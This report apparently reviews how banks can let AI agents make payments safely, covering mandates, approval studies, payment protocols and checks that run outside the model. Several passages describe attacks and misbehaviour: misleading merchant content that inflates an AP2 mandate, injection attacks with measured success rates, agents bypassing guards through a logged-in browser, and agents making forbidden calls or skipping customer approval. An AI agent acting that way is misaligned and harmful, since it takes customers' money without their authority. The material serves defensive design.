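In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 US adults from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. People who had to approve every action blocked only 59.6% of the excess actions, and about a third let the assistant buy the lounge pass.

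Fewer requests did not improve the results, which suggests that fatigue was not the main cause. A second group decided on only ten actions, because a model had already allowed eight harmless ones, and blocked 53.9% of the excess actions. A third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Its 35 members chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and received about 11 requests each. They blocked only about 40% of the excess actions, and 33 of them approved at least one.

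The sessions involved no real money and lasted only about 11 minutes, too short to show what happens after months of use. Some participants may also have wanted the actions they approved. In the group asked to approve each action individually, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful.

Better evidence on long-term habits comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, and their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same months. The reviewers may have grown careless, but the agents may also have improved, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

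Some users turn off approval requests entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent had blanket permission to act without asking. A bank can prevent this by not offering an "always allow" button for risky actions. It also shouldn't give an agent more freedom just because the customer has repeatedly approved its requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue more than trust.

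The information shown in an approval request seems to matter more than the number of requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's actions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to see only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file built from the raw invoices. The recipient and file name both look fine.

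| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The gap between the last two rows could be chance, but the drop from 55.0% is large. This suggests that a bank should write "Your security codes will go to this new number" instead of "Update contact details?" Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions. Asking customers whether they feel in control won't reveal the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

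*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that times checks during a task by weighing the time people spend confirming against the time they would spend redoing failed work. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The model minimises time, but a bank would also count lost money, which is a reason to place the check just before the agent commits an action.

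Approval is therefore a weak safeguard, but for an instant payment it is still better than a notification, which arrives too late to stop anything. Suppose we value the attention each request takes from the customer at 10p, and requests catch 60% of errors, close to the share of excess actions that Yan's first group blocked. With the earlier figures, asking about a £500 payment to a new payee is worthwhile if the agent gets more than about one in 1,900 wrong. For the internal transfer, the threshold is one in 30. At an error rate of 0.5%, the bank should require approval for the payment but not for the transfer. This holds even if we raise the 10p to 50p because each request makes customers a little less attentive to the next.

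### A proposed treatment for common actions

The table below applies this reasoning to a bank's own agent. It assumes the customer has logged in and asked for the action, or has authorised it in a mandate.

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Move money between the customer's own instant-access accounts | Act alone | The customer keeps the money and can move it back |
| Freeze a card | Act then notify | Freezing limits losses and is easy to undo, but the customer needs to know before reaching a till |
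| Pay a regular bill of the usual size to a saved payee | Act then notify | The payee is familiar and the amount is small enough to correct later |
| Pay a saved payee an unusual amount | Ask for approval | The agent may have misread the amount or picked the wrong payee |
| Pay or save a new payee | Ask for approval | The money is hard to recover, and a wrong entry affects later payments |
| Cancel a direct debit | Ask for approval | The harm, such as lapsed insurance, may appear only weeks later |
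| Raise the customer's payment limit | Ask for approval, with fresh authentication and a delay | Every later error or fraud can be larger |
| Send most of the balance to another bank | Pass to staff | One error could take most of the customer's money within seconds |
| Change the registered phone number or email address | Pass to staff | Later codes and alerts go to the new contact, so staff should confirm through the old one |
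| Close an account | Pass to staff | Someone has to check for incoming salary and unpaid bills, and the bank may be unable to reopen the account |
| Turn off payment alerts or raise the agent's own limits | Never | The agent would be removing the safeguards against its own errors |

The bank still has to define "usual" and "most", and the law may be stricter than the table. The agreed EU text requires strong authentication tied to a specific amount and payee when a customer places a payment order remotely, unless an exemption applies. An agent that pays bills without asking the customer would need to qualify for an exemption.

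Singapore's rules for e-wallets offer a sensible default for notifications. According to Shook Lin & Bok's *MAS Circular on Anti scam measures by MPIs Providing Personal Payment Accounts* (2026), providers should send an alert for every outgoing payment, although customers can later choose a higher threshold. Changing the threshold also triggers an alert.

The table rates each action separately, but actions that are harmless alone can cause harm together. An agent could move £4,000 out of savings and then pay twenty bills of £200 to saved payees without breaking any rule. A daily limit of, say, £500 on the total the agent may pay out would stop it after the second bill.

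## How a customer instructs an agent

A daily limit of £500 restrains an agent only if somebody has recorded it in a form that software can check. Customers give instructions in everyday language, such as "keep £1,000 and save the rest", so the bank has to turn them into a mandate before the agent acts.

For a single payment, the customer's approval largely establishes that the agent was authorised to make it. Standing instructions are harder because, as Mills points out, current frameworks assume a person who decides at the moment of the transaction, whereas an agent may act days or weeks after the customer last looked. The bank then has to show that the agent's authority is valid, still in force and wide enough to cover the particular action, which the customer's earlier consent does not prove on its own.

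The UK has no standard way to delegate such authority across different financial tasks, so for now each bank has to design its own mandates. Mills wants the FCA to set minimum conditions for mandates, preferably through its work on open finance, which extends data sharing beyond bank accounts. But Mills concedes that agents may spread faster than that work matures. According to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), the government is also asking, in its July 2026 consultation on payment rules, whether the law on consent needs to change for agents.

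### One sentence, two amounts

Suppose a current account holds £2,600 and the customer says, "Keep £1,000 and save the rest." Bills of £1,250 fall due tomorrow. (These numbers, and those in the mandate below, are illustrative.)

An agent that reads the sentence literally subtracts £1,000 from £2,600 and moves £1,600 into savings. When £1,250 in bills comes due the next day, the account holds only £1,000, so the customer is £250 short. An agent with a rule to set aside money for upcoming bills also subtracts the £1,250, so it moves only £350 (£2,600 − £1,250 − £1,000). The account still holds £1,000 after the bills are paid.

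The literal agent did the arithmetic correctly and used the right accounts, but it lacked what Mills calls goal data, meaning information about what the customer is trying to achieve. Moving money between a customer's own accounts is normally safe because the customer can move it back, but here the customer has less than a day to spot the transfer. If the savings account requires notice for withdrawals, the customer can't move the money back in time even after spotting it.

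The better rule still needs a time horizon. Suppose another bill of £400 falls due on Friday and the customer's salary arrives on Monday. If the rule covers only bills due within a day, the agent still moves £350, and the account is down to £600 by the weekend. If it covers all bills due before payday, the agent moves nothing, because Friday's bill already puts the customer £50 below the target.

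The agent also needs data on the customer's bills. A bank can see the direct debits and standing orders on its own accounts, but it can only guess at rent the customer pays manually. It can't see bills paid from an account elsewhere unless the customer shares that data. Which?, the UK consumer organisation, warned the FCA that gaps in data could create new forms of disadvantage, including for people who opt out of data sharing for privacy. In this example, a customer who opted out would get something close to the literal result.

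An agent that asked about every uncertainty would be tiresome, so it needs a way to choose its questions. One method is to work out the action under each plausible reading and ask only if the results differ enough to matter. Here they differ by £1,250, so the agent should ask, "You have £1,250 of bills due tomorrow. Should I set that aside first?" If no bills were due before payday, both readings would give the same transfer, so the agent wouldn't need to ask. The agent also has to ask whether the customer means today only or every month, because the sentence doesn't make this clear. If the customer doesn't answer, the smaller, one-off transfer is the safer default because the customer can save more later.

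### What goes into the mandate

Ashfords argues that consent to an agent needs more than a clause in the terms. It has to be turned into limits that the system can apply. If those limits are vague, hidden or hard to change, the customer has formally consented but hasn't gained real control. Assuming the customer wants the savings instruction to repeat each month, the mandate might read as follows.

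| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | This customer and the bank's own agent, which can't pass the authority to another agent |
| Accounts | The current account, as the source of the money |
| Permitted actions | Transfers into savings only |
| Recipients | The customer's instant-access savings account |
| Limit per payment | £500 |
| Limit per period | £500 a month |
| Conditions | Run today and then on the day after each payday, after setting aside £1,000 and every bill due before the next payday |
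| End date | Twelve months from today |
| When to ask | If the salary hasn't arrived, if a bill is unusually large, or if the transfer would exceed a limit |

The limits protect the customer if the conditions fail. Suppose the software misses the £1,250 of bills and tries to move £1,600. The mandate caps the transfer at £500, which leaves £2,100 in the account. Every bill still gets paid, and the customer is left with £850, which is £150 less than they wanted.

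The mandate needs a limit per period for the same reason that bill payments need a daily limit. *SoK* (2026), a review of blockchain payments between agents, notes that a series of payments can exceed the user's intended limit even though each payment is valid.

*Provable Authority* (2026) gives a business example. An employee lets an agent pay approved suppliers within two limits, $5,000 and $25,000, and the agent can't delegate further. The agent can propose a larger payment, which the employee may approve personally. That approval covers only that payment and leaves the agent's mandate unchanged. Retail banks should copy this rule, because a customer who approves a single £900 transfer to savings has not asked for a higher limit.

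Customers with several mandates also need to rank them. "Save the rest" and "pay off my credit card" both apply to the same £350, and the customer may never have considered which comes first.

### Reading it back and keeping a record

Before the mandate takes effect, the bank restates it in plain words. For the savings instruction, the bank could show the customer: "Today we'll move £350 to your savings. After each payday, we'll move what's left once we've set aside £1,000 plus enough for your bills. We'll never move more than £500 a month. This instruction ends in 12 months."

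Ordinary software should produce this text from the stored fields. If the language model writes it, the text can differ from what the model stored. For example, the model might record a limit of £5,000 but repeat the customer's figure of £500 in the text.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of an agent payment protocol, shows how a mandate can authorize more than the user requested. For example, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. A dishonest merchant misleads the agent into drafting a mandate for up to $80 with no restriction on who receives the money, and the user signs because nothing looks wrong. The paper proposes that trusted software display the exact maximum, state plainly when there is no restriction on recipients, reject a maximum above the user's limit, and sign only what it displayed.

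The customer then authenticates, for instance with a fingerprint. This must come after the restatement, because otherwise the bank can prove that the customer was present but not what they agreed to. A spoken request is a convenient way to start, but a voice is weak proof of identity now that software can imitate it.

The bank stores the mandate with the customer's original words, the restatement, and the time and method of authentication. The original words matter because agents often summarize long conversations. In simulated rent payments, *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) found that permissions based on a summary allowed an attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while permissions based on the user's own words never did.

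They also help reveal a mandate that was wrong from the start. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) simulated a bank that accidentally reversed the order of two priorities when passing an authorised instruction to its software. The software then handled the payment differently in 4 of 32 distinct situations. It always followed the rule it had received, so a record of its actions alone would show no error.

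Customers should get a copy too. In the US, Regulation E already requires this for regular electronic payments that a consumer authorises in advance. The consumer has to sign or similarly authenticate a written authorisation, and whoever obtains it has to give the consumer a copy.

### Reminding, renewing and revoking

A mandate can become unsuitable when the customer's circumstances change, for example if their rent rises, a partner moves out, or a new job pays on a different day. Mills doubts that one-off consent is enough for an agent that keeps acting, partly because harm may occur before the customer knows about it.

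In a useful reminder, the bank tells the customer what the agent has done and what it may still do, for example, "We moved £350 this month. We can move up to £150 more." At renewal, the bank can show the whole record. If the customer moved money back out of savings in four of the past twelve months, the £1,000 target is probably too low, and the bank should say so on the renewal screen instead of offering only a "continue" button.

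If a customer ignores the request to renew a savings mandate, the bank can let it lapse, since the money stays in the current account. But letting a mandate that pays the electricity bill lapse could lead to missed payments, so the bank should warn the customer several times and offer to replace that mandate with an ordinary direct debit.

Revoking a mandate should be easier than setting it up. The customer should be able to do it in the app, by phone or by telling the agent to stop, and a separate pause button would suit someone who only wants to skip a month. Existing notice periods for stopping payments are too long for an agent that can decide on a payment and send it within seconds. Regulation E lets a US consumer stop a regular payment by telling the bank at least three business days ahead, and UK rules generally let a customer cancel a future-dated payment until the end of the previous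 business day. Revocation therefore has to stop every payment that the bank has not yet committed, which depends on the checks described in the next section.

A customer may try to revoke an outside agent's access in the wrong place. For example, deleting the agent's app does not necessarily cancel the token the bank issued. Mills notes that revocation currently works differently on each platform. A bank can reduce the confusion by listing every live mandate in its own app, with a button to end each one.

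### How payment protocols record authority

Several protocols give agents a standard way to prove their authority, mostly for shopping. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the most fully specified of the four schemes below. Its official text, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines one record for the merchant of what the agent buys and another for the payment firms of how it pays. Kurz and colleagues also cite version 0.2, having consulted the specification at the end of September 2026.

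Each AP2 record can be open or closed. If the customer is present, the agent assembles the purchase, and the customer sees the finished checkout and signs a closed mandate, which amounts to an approval. If the customer will be away, the process has more steps:

1. The agent drafts an open mandate containing constraints. According to AP2's summary, these can include a budget and the payment methods the agent may use.
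2. A "trusted surface" shows the constraints to the customer and obtains a signature. This has to be ordinary software, because AP2 doesn't allow a language model to do the job.
3. The open mandate includes the agent's public key, so that another agent can't use it.
4. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a closed mandate with its own key and presents both records.
5. The merchant and the payment firms check the purchase against the constraints and return signed receipts.

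AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. It also forbids an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases. These rules suit buying a camera, but AP2 is a poor fit for the savings instruction, which repeats every month and involves no merchant or checkout.

The specification does not cover how the agent works out what the customer wants, how one agent could delegate to another, or how long firms should keep the records for disputes. Businesses can now support AP2 mandates through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a broader standard for shopping by agents. UCP's version of 25 August 2026 includes them as an optional extension, which works only if both the business and the agent's platform support it.

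Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, published in 2026, records what the user authorised as a chain of signed constraints, according to *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026). A later link in such a chain can show that a purchase respects the limits in an earlier one, but not that the customer meant those limits.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, is narrower in scope. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, a secondary account, says it lets an agent sign its web requests so that the recipient can check that the agent is genuine. The signature doesn't include what the customer allowed. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) describes the protocol and its companion programme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, as together confirming the agent's identity and the user's authorisation.

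With variable recurring payments, part of UK open banking, the customer authenticates once with the bank and lets a payment firm take varying amounts, up to a maximum per payment and per period. The largest UK banks have to support this for "sweeping" (moving money between a customer's own accounts), while other uses depend on commercial agreements. Later payments within the limits need no new approval, so for these payments Mills overstates the problem in arguing that open banking consent can't accommodate an agent acting over days or weeks because a person has to click "approve".

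They would suit the savings instruction well, except that the consent has no field for its most important condition, "after setting aside my bills". With a limit of £2,000 per payment, the bank would accept both the £350 transfer and the £1,600 one. The payment firm or its agent has to apply the condition.

| Scheme | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A purchase, or limits on a future purchase, with signatures | How the agent interpreted the request, and how to resolve disputes |
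| Verifiable Intent | A chain of signed limits | Whether the limits match what the customer meant |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Which agent sent a request | What the customer authorised |
| Variable recurring payments | Limits per payment and per period | The purpose, conditions such as bills due, and whether an agent chose the amount |

All four can work perfectly while the customer gets the wrong result. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that the shopping protocols provide strong evidence for the facts they sign but don't show that the signed basket matched the person's request. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan give the example of a software agent that books non-refundable flights for the wrong week. They propose adding acceptance criteria to the signed instruction, so that someone can later judge whether the agent did the job. For the savings instruction, one criterion might be that no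 bill fails for lack of funds before the next payday.

### Evidence of what the customer saw

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested how easily misleading content could exploit this gap in AP2. The study ran three types of attack against an unmodified deployment of version 0.2, using two releases of a small model called Flash-Lite, with success rates of 56%, 73.3% and 90%. A stronger model might resist better, but a protocol's maintainers can't control which models other companies connect to it.

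They propose adding checks to the protocol itself that tie the payment credentials, the basket and the spending to what the user authorised. Kurz and colleagues summarise the proposal as binding spending authority to evidence of what the customer was shown. In the tests, the checks blocked the two types of attack that relied on forgery and raised no false alarms. For the third type, the checks required the user to confirm only if the original request had no spending limit. This is another reason to put a limit in every mandate, since it protects the customer and avoids the extra confirmation.

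A bank could apply the same principle to the savings instruction. Its software would compute a digital fingerprint of the exact restatement on the screen and include that fingerprint in the record that the customer signs. If the customer later denied agreeing to a £1,600 transfer, the bank could produce the text and show that nobody had altered it, though the customer would have the better argument if the text never mentioned £1,600.

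Such evidence shows what appeared on the screen, but not whether the customer understood it. *Approve What, Exactly?* acknowledges that trustworthy displays only partly close the gap between a valid signature and the user's intent. Hossain and colleagues found that people approved about a quarter of an agent's unsafe actions even when the request stated the consequence clearly.

### How much control people want to keep

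The best UK evidence on delegation comes from Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, an online survey for the Mills Review. In April 2026, the research firm Yonder questioned 5,026 people with a day-to-day bank account, using quotas to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing and internet ability. Each person read three versions of one of five financial tasks, each version giving the AI more freedom than the last. The table shows the share who said they would "definitely" or "probably" use each version.

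| Task | AI recommends | AI acts with permission each time | AI acts alone within preset rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money between own accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| All tasks | 36% | 30% | 20% |

Moving money between one's own accounts, the task closest to the savings example, was the least popular. Yonder describes this as the case where AI has direct control over moving money, but the task also came last in the version where the AI only gives advice, so control can't be the whole explanation. People may see little to gain from help with something they can do in a few taps.

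Among people aged 25 to 34, 30% would let an AI act alone within preset rules, compared with 7% of those aged 75 and over. People's reasons for using AI change with how much it can do on its own. Saving time was the strongest driver of interest in the two more limited versions but ranked seventh of eight for the autonomous one, where the top drivers were feeling less stressed and avoiding mistakes.

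Respondents could choose up to three things that would make them more likely to use AI for their finances. Clear rules protecting them if something went wrong were the most common choice, at 32%, followed by a proven record of accuracy, at 30%. An easy way to opt out or reach a human drew 22%, and 24% said nothing on the list would persuade them. A bank can build the opt-out itself, but protective rules depend on law, and a record of accuracy depends on results over time.

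These answers show what people said they would do with hypothetical products. Everyone also saw the versions in the same order, from least to most autonomous, which may have exaggerated the fall in interest. Still, the preference for control fits what people said in eight focus groups that the FCA ran in London and Leeds in March. One participant said, "When I become more accustomed, I can open it up to do more things". This suggests starting with low limits and letting the customer ask for higher ones.

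Industry research has similar findings but is harder to assess. GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026) reports that 64% of UK consumers surveyed were open to AI managing recurring payments if they kept control over limits or final approval. The most common requirement, chosen by 45%, was approval of every payment. GoCardless gives no sample size or method, and it sells recurring payment services. It also found people far more comfortable with AI changing or cancelling existing payments than with AI switching providers, whereas switching was one of the more popular tasks in Yonder's survey. The two surveys probably asked about different things, so a bank should test its service with its own customers before relying on either.

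### Joint accounts, attorneys and vulnerable customers

AP2 describes a single user who signs, but many bank accounts have two owners. On most UK joint accounts, either holder can make payments alone, so either could presumably give an agent a mandate. The bank should be careful here. In the savings example, if one partner tells the agent to "save the rest" into an account in that partner's name, the other loses access to £350 of shared money every month.

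A fair arrangement would let either joint account holder alone authorise transfers that stay within jointly held accounts, but require both to approve a standing mandate that moves money out. The bank should notify both holders about any mandate, and either should be able to revoke it. If the account requires both signatures for payments, the mandate should require both too, so that an agent can't be used to bypass that rule.

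Notifying joint account holders also carries risks. An abusive partner could use the agent to monitor the other's spending, or learn from an alert that the other is saving money to leave. Bank staff therefore need a way to separate the holders' alerts and suspend an agent's access when either holder reports abuse.

In England and Wales, a customer can use a lasting power of attorney to appoint someone, called an attorney, to manage their finances, even after the customer loses mental capacity. (US law often calls this person an "agent", which can be confused with an AI agent.) Attorneys generally have to make decisions themselves unless the document allows them to delegate. Using software to pay a known care-home bill looks like an administrative task, while letting it choose investments looks much more like delegating a decision. A cautious bank would allow the bill payment but ask for explicit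 authority in the document before letting the software choose investments.

The bank also has to verify the attorney's authority. Some powers of attorney require several attorneys to act together, so one of them can't set up a mandate alone. When the attorney takes over, the bank needs to review the mandates the customer created earlier. Stopping them all could leave bills unpaid, so the bank might keep essential payments running, pause the rest and ask the attorney which to renew.

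Financially vulnerable customers may be more willing to delegate. In Yonder's survey, 28% of financially vulnerable people said they would use an AI that acts alone within preset rules, compared with 20% of all respondents. An agent could help someone who struggles to keep track of bills, but that person may also be less able to absorb a mistake. For example, if the literal savings transfer causes a £250 shortfall, a customer without other savings may miss the rent.

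Some customers also misunderstand their protection. Yonder asked people what they could do if advice from a general-purpose AI tool went wrong. Only 40% knew that they had no formal way to complain or to take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK consumers and financial firms. Among those who already used AI for their finances, 41% wrongly thought they could do at least one of these. When a customer connects an outside agent, the bank should explain how to complain, and about whom, before asking the customer to authenticate.

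The bank can help in fairly simple ways, such as offering the restatement aloud or in large print, starting with low limits, and letting the customer name a relative who receives alerts but can't move money. A customer whose illness sometimes leads to reckless spending could, while well, add a rule to the mandate that delays any increase in limits by several days. Mills also expects some people to avoid AI because of disability, language, low confidence or distrust. They need access to the same services through staff or the ordinary app.

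## Checking each action before the bank commits to it

A mandate is only a record, so to limit an agent, the bank needs software that compares every proposed action with the mandate and refuses the ones that don't comply. That software has to run outside the language model.

The agent should only propose an action, and the bank's system should decide whether to carry it out. If the bank relies on an instruction to the agent, such as "Never move more than £500 a month", the model will usually comply. But language models make up answers, lose track of long tasks and react to small changes in wording, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. Any of these faults could lead the agent to leave an earlier transfer out of its total. A few lines of ordinary code that add up the month's transfers from the bank's own records will give the same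 answer every time.

### Putting the decision outside the model

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a guard that intercepts each tool call, collects the relevant facts from the service's own records, and runs the call only if a written policy allows it. It refuses the call if any fact is missing. It doesn't count the agent's own statements as evidence, so an agent can't push a payment through by claiming that the customer approved it.

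In tests with five small models in simulated customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies, the agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade when they ran without the guard, and none with it. They completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 68.9% when it only blocked forbidden calls. When it also reported which rule a call had broken, they completed 70.9% and repeated fewer blocked calls. A bank should give its agent the same feedback, because an agent that learns a payment needs approval can ask for it.

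The guard's designers also wrote a search for a similar action that the policy would allow. For example, if a customer has spent £60 of a £100 budget and the agent proposes spending £70, the search might suggest £40. The smaller amount is fine for a transfer to savings but would leave a £70 bill partly unpaid, so a bank should ask the customer before changing the amount of a payment to someone else.

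The guard's protection depends on accurate records and on the agent having no other way to reach the money. If the agent can also operate the bank's website in a logged-in browser, it can bypass the checks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that the policy must also be correct. Some rules require judgement, which *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) treats as a basic difficulty for guards of this kind. Software can establish that £180 is less than £500, but it will sometimes misjudge whether a plumber's bill "looks unusual".

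Outside checks can't stop text in an invoice or email from misleading an agent, but they limit what the agent can do afterwards. In another of Sankar and colleagues' tests, attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 22.3% of the time without the guard and 3.8% with it. However, the guard in that test gave the agent no permission to change anything, so the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, which makes the guard unsuitable for a bank that wants its agent to pay bills. *NOMOS* (2026) tested a less restrictive guard on banking tasks. It refused every payment to an attacker's account, but it didn't refuse payments that the agent wrongly diverted to people the customer had paid before. The bank has to rely on its limits on amounts for those payments.

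### The checks on one payment

Suppose a mandate lets an agent pay saved tradespeople up to £200 at a time and £500 a month, with the customer's approval for anything above £100. The agent proposes to pay the plumber £180. (These numbers are illustrative.)

The bank's software first establishes which agent is making the request and for which customer. It checks the signature on requests from outside agents. For the bank's own agent, it should also confirm that the model, tools and instructions are the versions the bank released, because an update can change how the agent behaves.

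The checkpoint then looks up the mandate, and it must use the live record because a copy may still show authority that has been revoked. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested a system in which eight checkpoints each held a copy of an agent's authority. When they revoked it, two receivers accepted and stored the message, but the researchers had deliberately cut the link between one receiver and its four checkpoints. Those four still let through every call that reached them, 112 of the 225 in the test. Because the researchers created the fault, the result isn't a failure rate, but it does mean that a bank can't treat "revocation received" as proof that an agent has stopped. A checkpoint that can't reach the live record should refuse the payment.

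The bank next checks the payment limits. The £180 is within the £200 limit per payment, but whether it is within the monthly limit depends on everything the agent has already paid, including payments the bank has committed to but not yet sent. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a gate that applies 28 fixed rules immediately before any call that changes something. If the agent makes several calls at once, the gate checks each one independently, so a bank that copied this design would need to add a running total that all the checks share.

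The software should take the recipient's account number from the customer's saved payees, not from text the model generates. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to details such as card numbers. Its system stores what the user entered, and later steps read the stored value, so the model cannot change a digit.

Some instructions don't name a recipient. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example "refund the person who sent me money last week." A rule that simply lets the agent list transactions and send money would allow it to send any amount to anyone. A better rule limits payments based on what the agent has already seen. The agent must list the transactions first, and can then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in the past week's entries.

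Since £180 is above £100, the payment also needs approval. The software checks that the approval names this amount and this recipient, hasn't expired, and hasn't already been used for another payment. If the plumber corrects the invoice to £195, the customer has to approve again. Agents often skip asking for approval. In the customer service tests, Sankar and colleagues' guard stopped 1,702 calls, and 338 of them would have changed something without the customer's confirmation.

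The bank's existing fraud system then scores the payment, but a model trained on people's habits could flag an agent that pays at odd hours or in quick succession. Payment routes may offer further protection. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026), which cover the US central bank's instant payment route, list fraud tools such as thresholds for account activity and "negative lists" of accounts. Because FedNow payments are instant, the bank has to finish screening before it sends one.

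Finally, the software checks that it can store a record of the outcome. If the record system is down, the bank should hold the payment, because it would otherwise have no evidence of why it paid.

A payment has to pass all of these checks, so their order matters mainly for convenience. It makes sense to run the other checks once before asking the customer for approval. Otherwise a customer might approve a payment that the bank then refuses because it fails another check.

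### Why the bank has to check again at commitment

Suppose the customer approves the £180 payment at 9 a.m., to be sent at 6 p.m. At noon the plumber cancels the job, and the customer revokes the mandate. The morning's checks were correct at the time, but if the bank relies on them, it will still pay at 6 p.m.

Kurz and colleagues build their model of delegated payments around this gap. The bank may commit a payment only if a set of conditions, which they call the gate, holds at the moment of commitment. In simplified notation:

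A = I ∧ S ∧ P ∧ Z ∧ C ∧ H ∧ ¬R ∧ K ∧ W

Here "∧" means "and", "¬" means "not", and A is true if the bank may commit the payment.

| Symbol | Condition | For the plumber's £180 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Identity | The bank has confirmed who is acting, including the agent |
| S | Scope | The mandate is in date and covers this payment |
| P | Policy | The payment follows the bank's own rules |
| Z | Support | The bank has evidence for the facts it relies on, such as the invoice |
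| C | Configuration | The model, tools and instructions are those that the mandate specifies |
| H | Human control | The customer has approved this payment, if it needs approval |
| R | Revocation | True if a revocation has taken effect, so it must be false |
| K | Recovery | The bank has enough suitable cover for the possible loss |
| W | Recording | The bank can write the outcome record |

The model has no separate symbol for fraud screening, because each service is responsible for its own. H also covers a person who monitors the agent instead of approving each payment, subject to a timing condition explained in the section on supervision.

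A second rule enforces the spending cap. If the cap is B, the customer has already used c, and the new payment is v, then c + v must not exceed B. The bank has to check the gate, add v to the running total and write the outcome record in one indivisible step, so that if any part fails, none of it takes effect.

### Two payments that each fit the limit

The indivisible step matters when two payments arrive close together. In the paper's basic case, the cap is 100, 20 is already used, and the payment is 60. If we add a second payment of 30 as an illustration, each payment fits alone (20 + 60 = 80 and 20 + 30 = 50), but together they bring the total to 110, which is over the cap.

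| Step | Bank reuses the old total | Bank checks and books in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of 60 | 20 + 60 = 80, accepted | 20 + 60 = 80, accepted, and the total becomes 80 |
| Payment of 30 | 20 + 30 = 50, accepted | 80 + 30 = 110, held |
| Final total | 110 | 80 |

If the payment of 30 arrives first, the bank accepts it and holds the payment of 60 instead. The cap works either way, but the customer may care a lot about which payment goes through, so the bank should tell the customer which payment it is holding and offer to swap them if the other hasn't gone out yet.

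People rarely make two payments within the same second, but an agent easily can, especially if a customer has several mandates or agents drawing on one limit. Similar problems can arise in the protocols agents use to pay. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) modelled four of these protocols, including AP2, and found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. They conclude that individually valid steps can still combine into a payment or service that doesn't match what the user authorised. Many such faults appear only when an agent retries a request or runs several sessions at once.

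### What the tests of the gate found

Kurz and colleagues tested their model on 144 simulated histories in which something might change between the first check and commitment, such as the customer withdrawing authority or evidence expiring. Their reference version allowed the payment or other action in 21 histories and blocked it in 123. Two versions that checked the current state made the same decisions in all 144. A version that reused the earlier state wrongly allowed the action in 23 of the 123 histories where the reference version blocked it.

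They also simulated two payments of 40 competing for the same limits, in 624 sequences of events. Reusing old figures for the available money led to wrong decisions in 188 sequences. Checking current figures led to none, but 56 sequences still ended above the limit because the bank lowered it after accepting a payment. No check at commitment can prevent that, so the bank has to review the payments it has already accepted whenever it cuts a limit.

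The recovery condition, K, is less familiar. As an illustration, suppose a bank has £4,000 set aside for any agent error, plus £6,000 of insurance that covers only card payments. Its outstanding card payments could lose £4,000, and an agent now proposes a bank transfer that could lose £6,000. Only the £4,000 set aside can cover the transfer, which leaves £2,000 of the possible loss uncovered. Adding all the cover together hides this shortfall, because the total cover and the total possible loss are both £10,000. In the tests, this method wrongly accepted 69 of 576 configurations.

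The researchers constructed all the payments, losses and events, so 23 out of 123 doesn't show how often a real bank would release a payment wrongly. The tests used no language model, and the same team wrote the rules and the reference version. The tests do support the argument that an old answer can be wrong even if the original check was perfect.

A bank should use the fresh check and the shared total for every payment. Both add little delay when the limit covers a single customer, because only that customer's payments have to wait for each other, although the paper doesn't measure speed. Checking recovery cover for every £180 payment seems excessive. Recovery cover would be more useful as a ceiling on the total that all the bank's agents can have at risk at once, which would also limit the damage from a faulty update.

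### Sending each payment only once

Even when the gate correctly approves a payment, the bank can still send it twice. Suppose the agent submits the £180 payment to the plumber and gets no reply. The request may never have arrived, it may still be on its way, or the bank may have paid and its reply got lost. The agent can't tell which of these happened, so if it tries again, the plumber may get £360.

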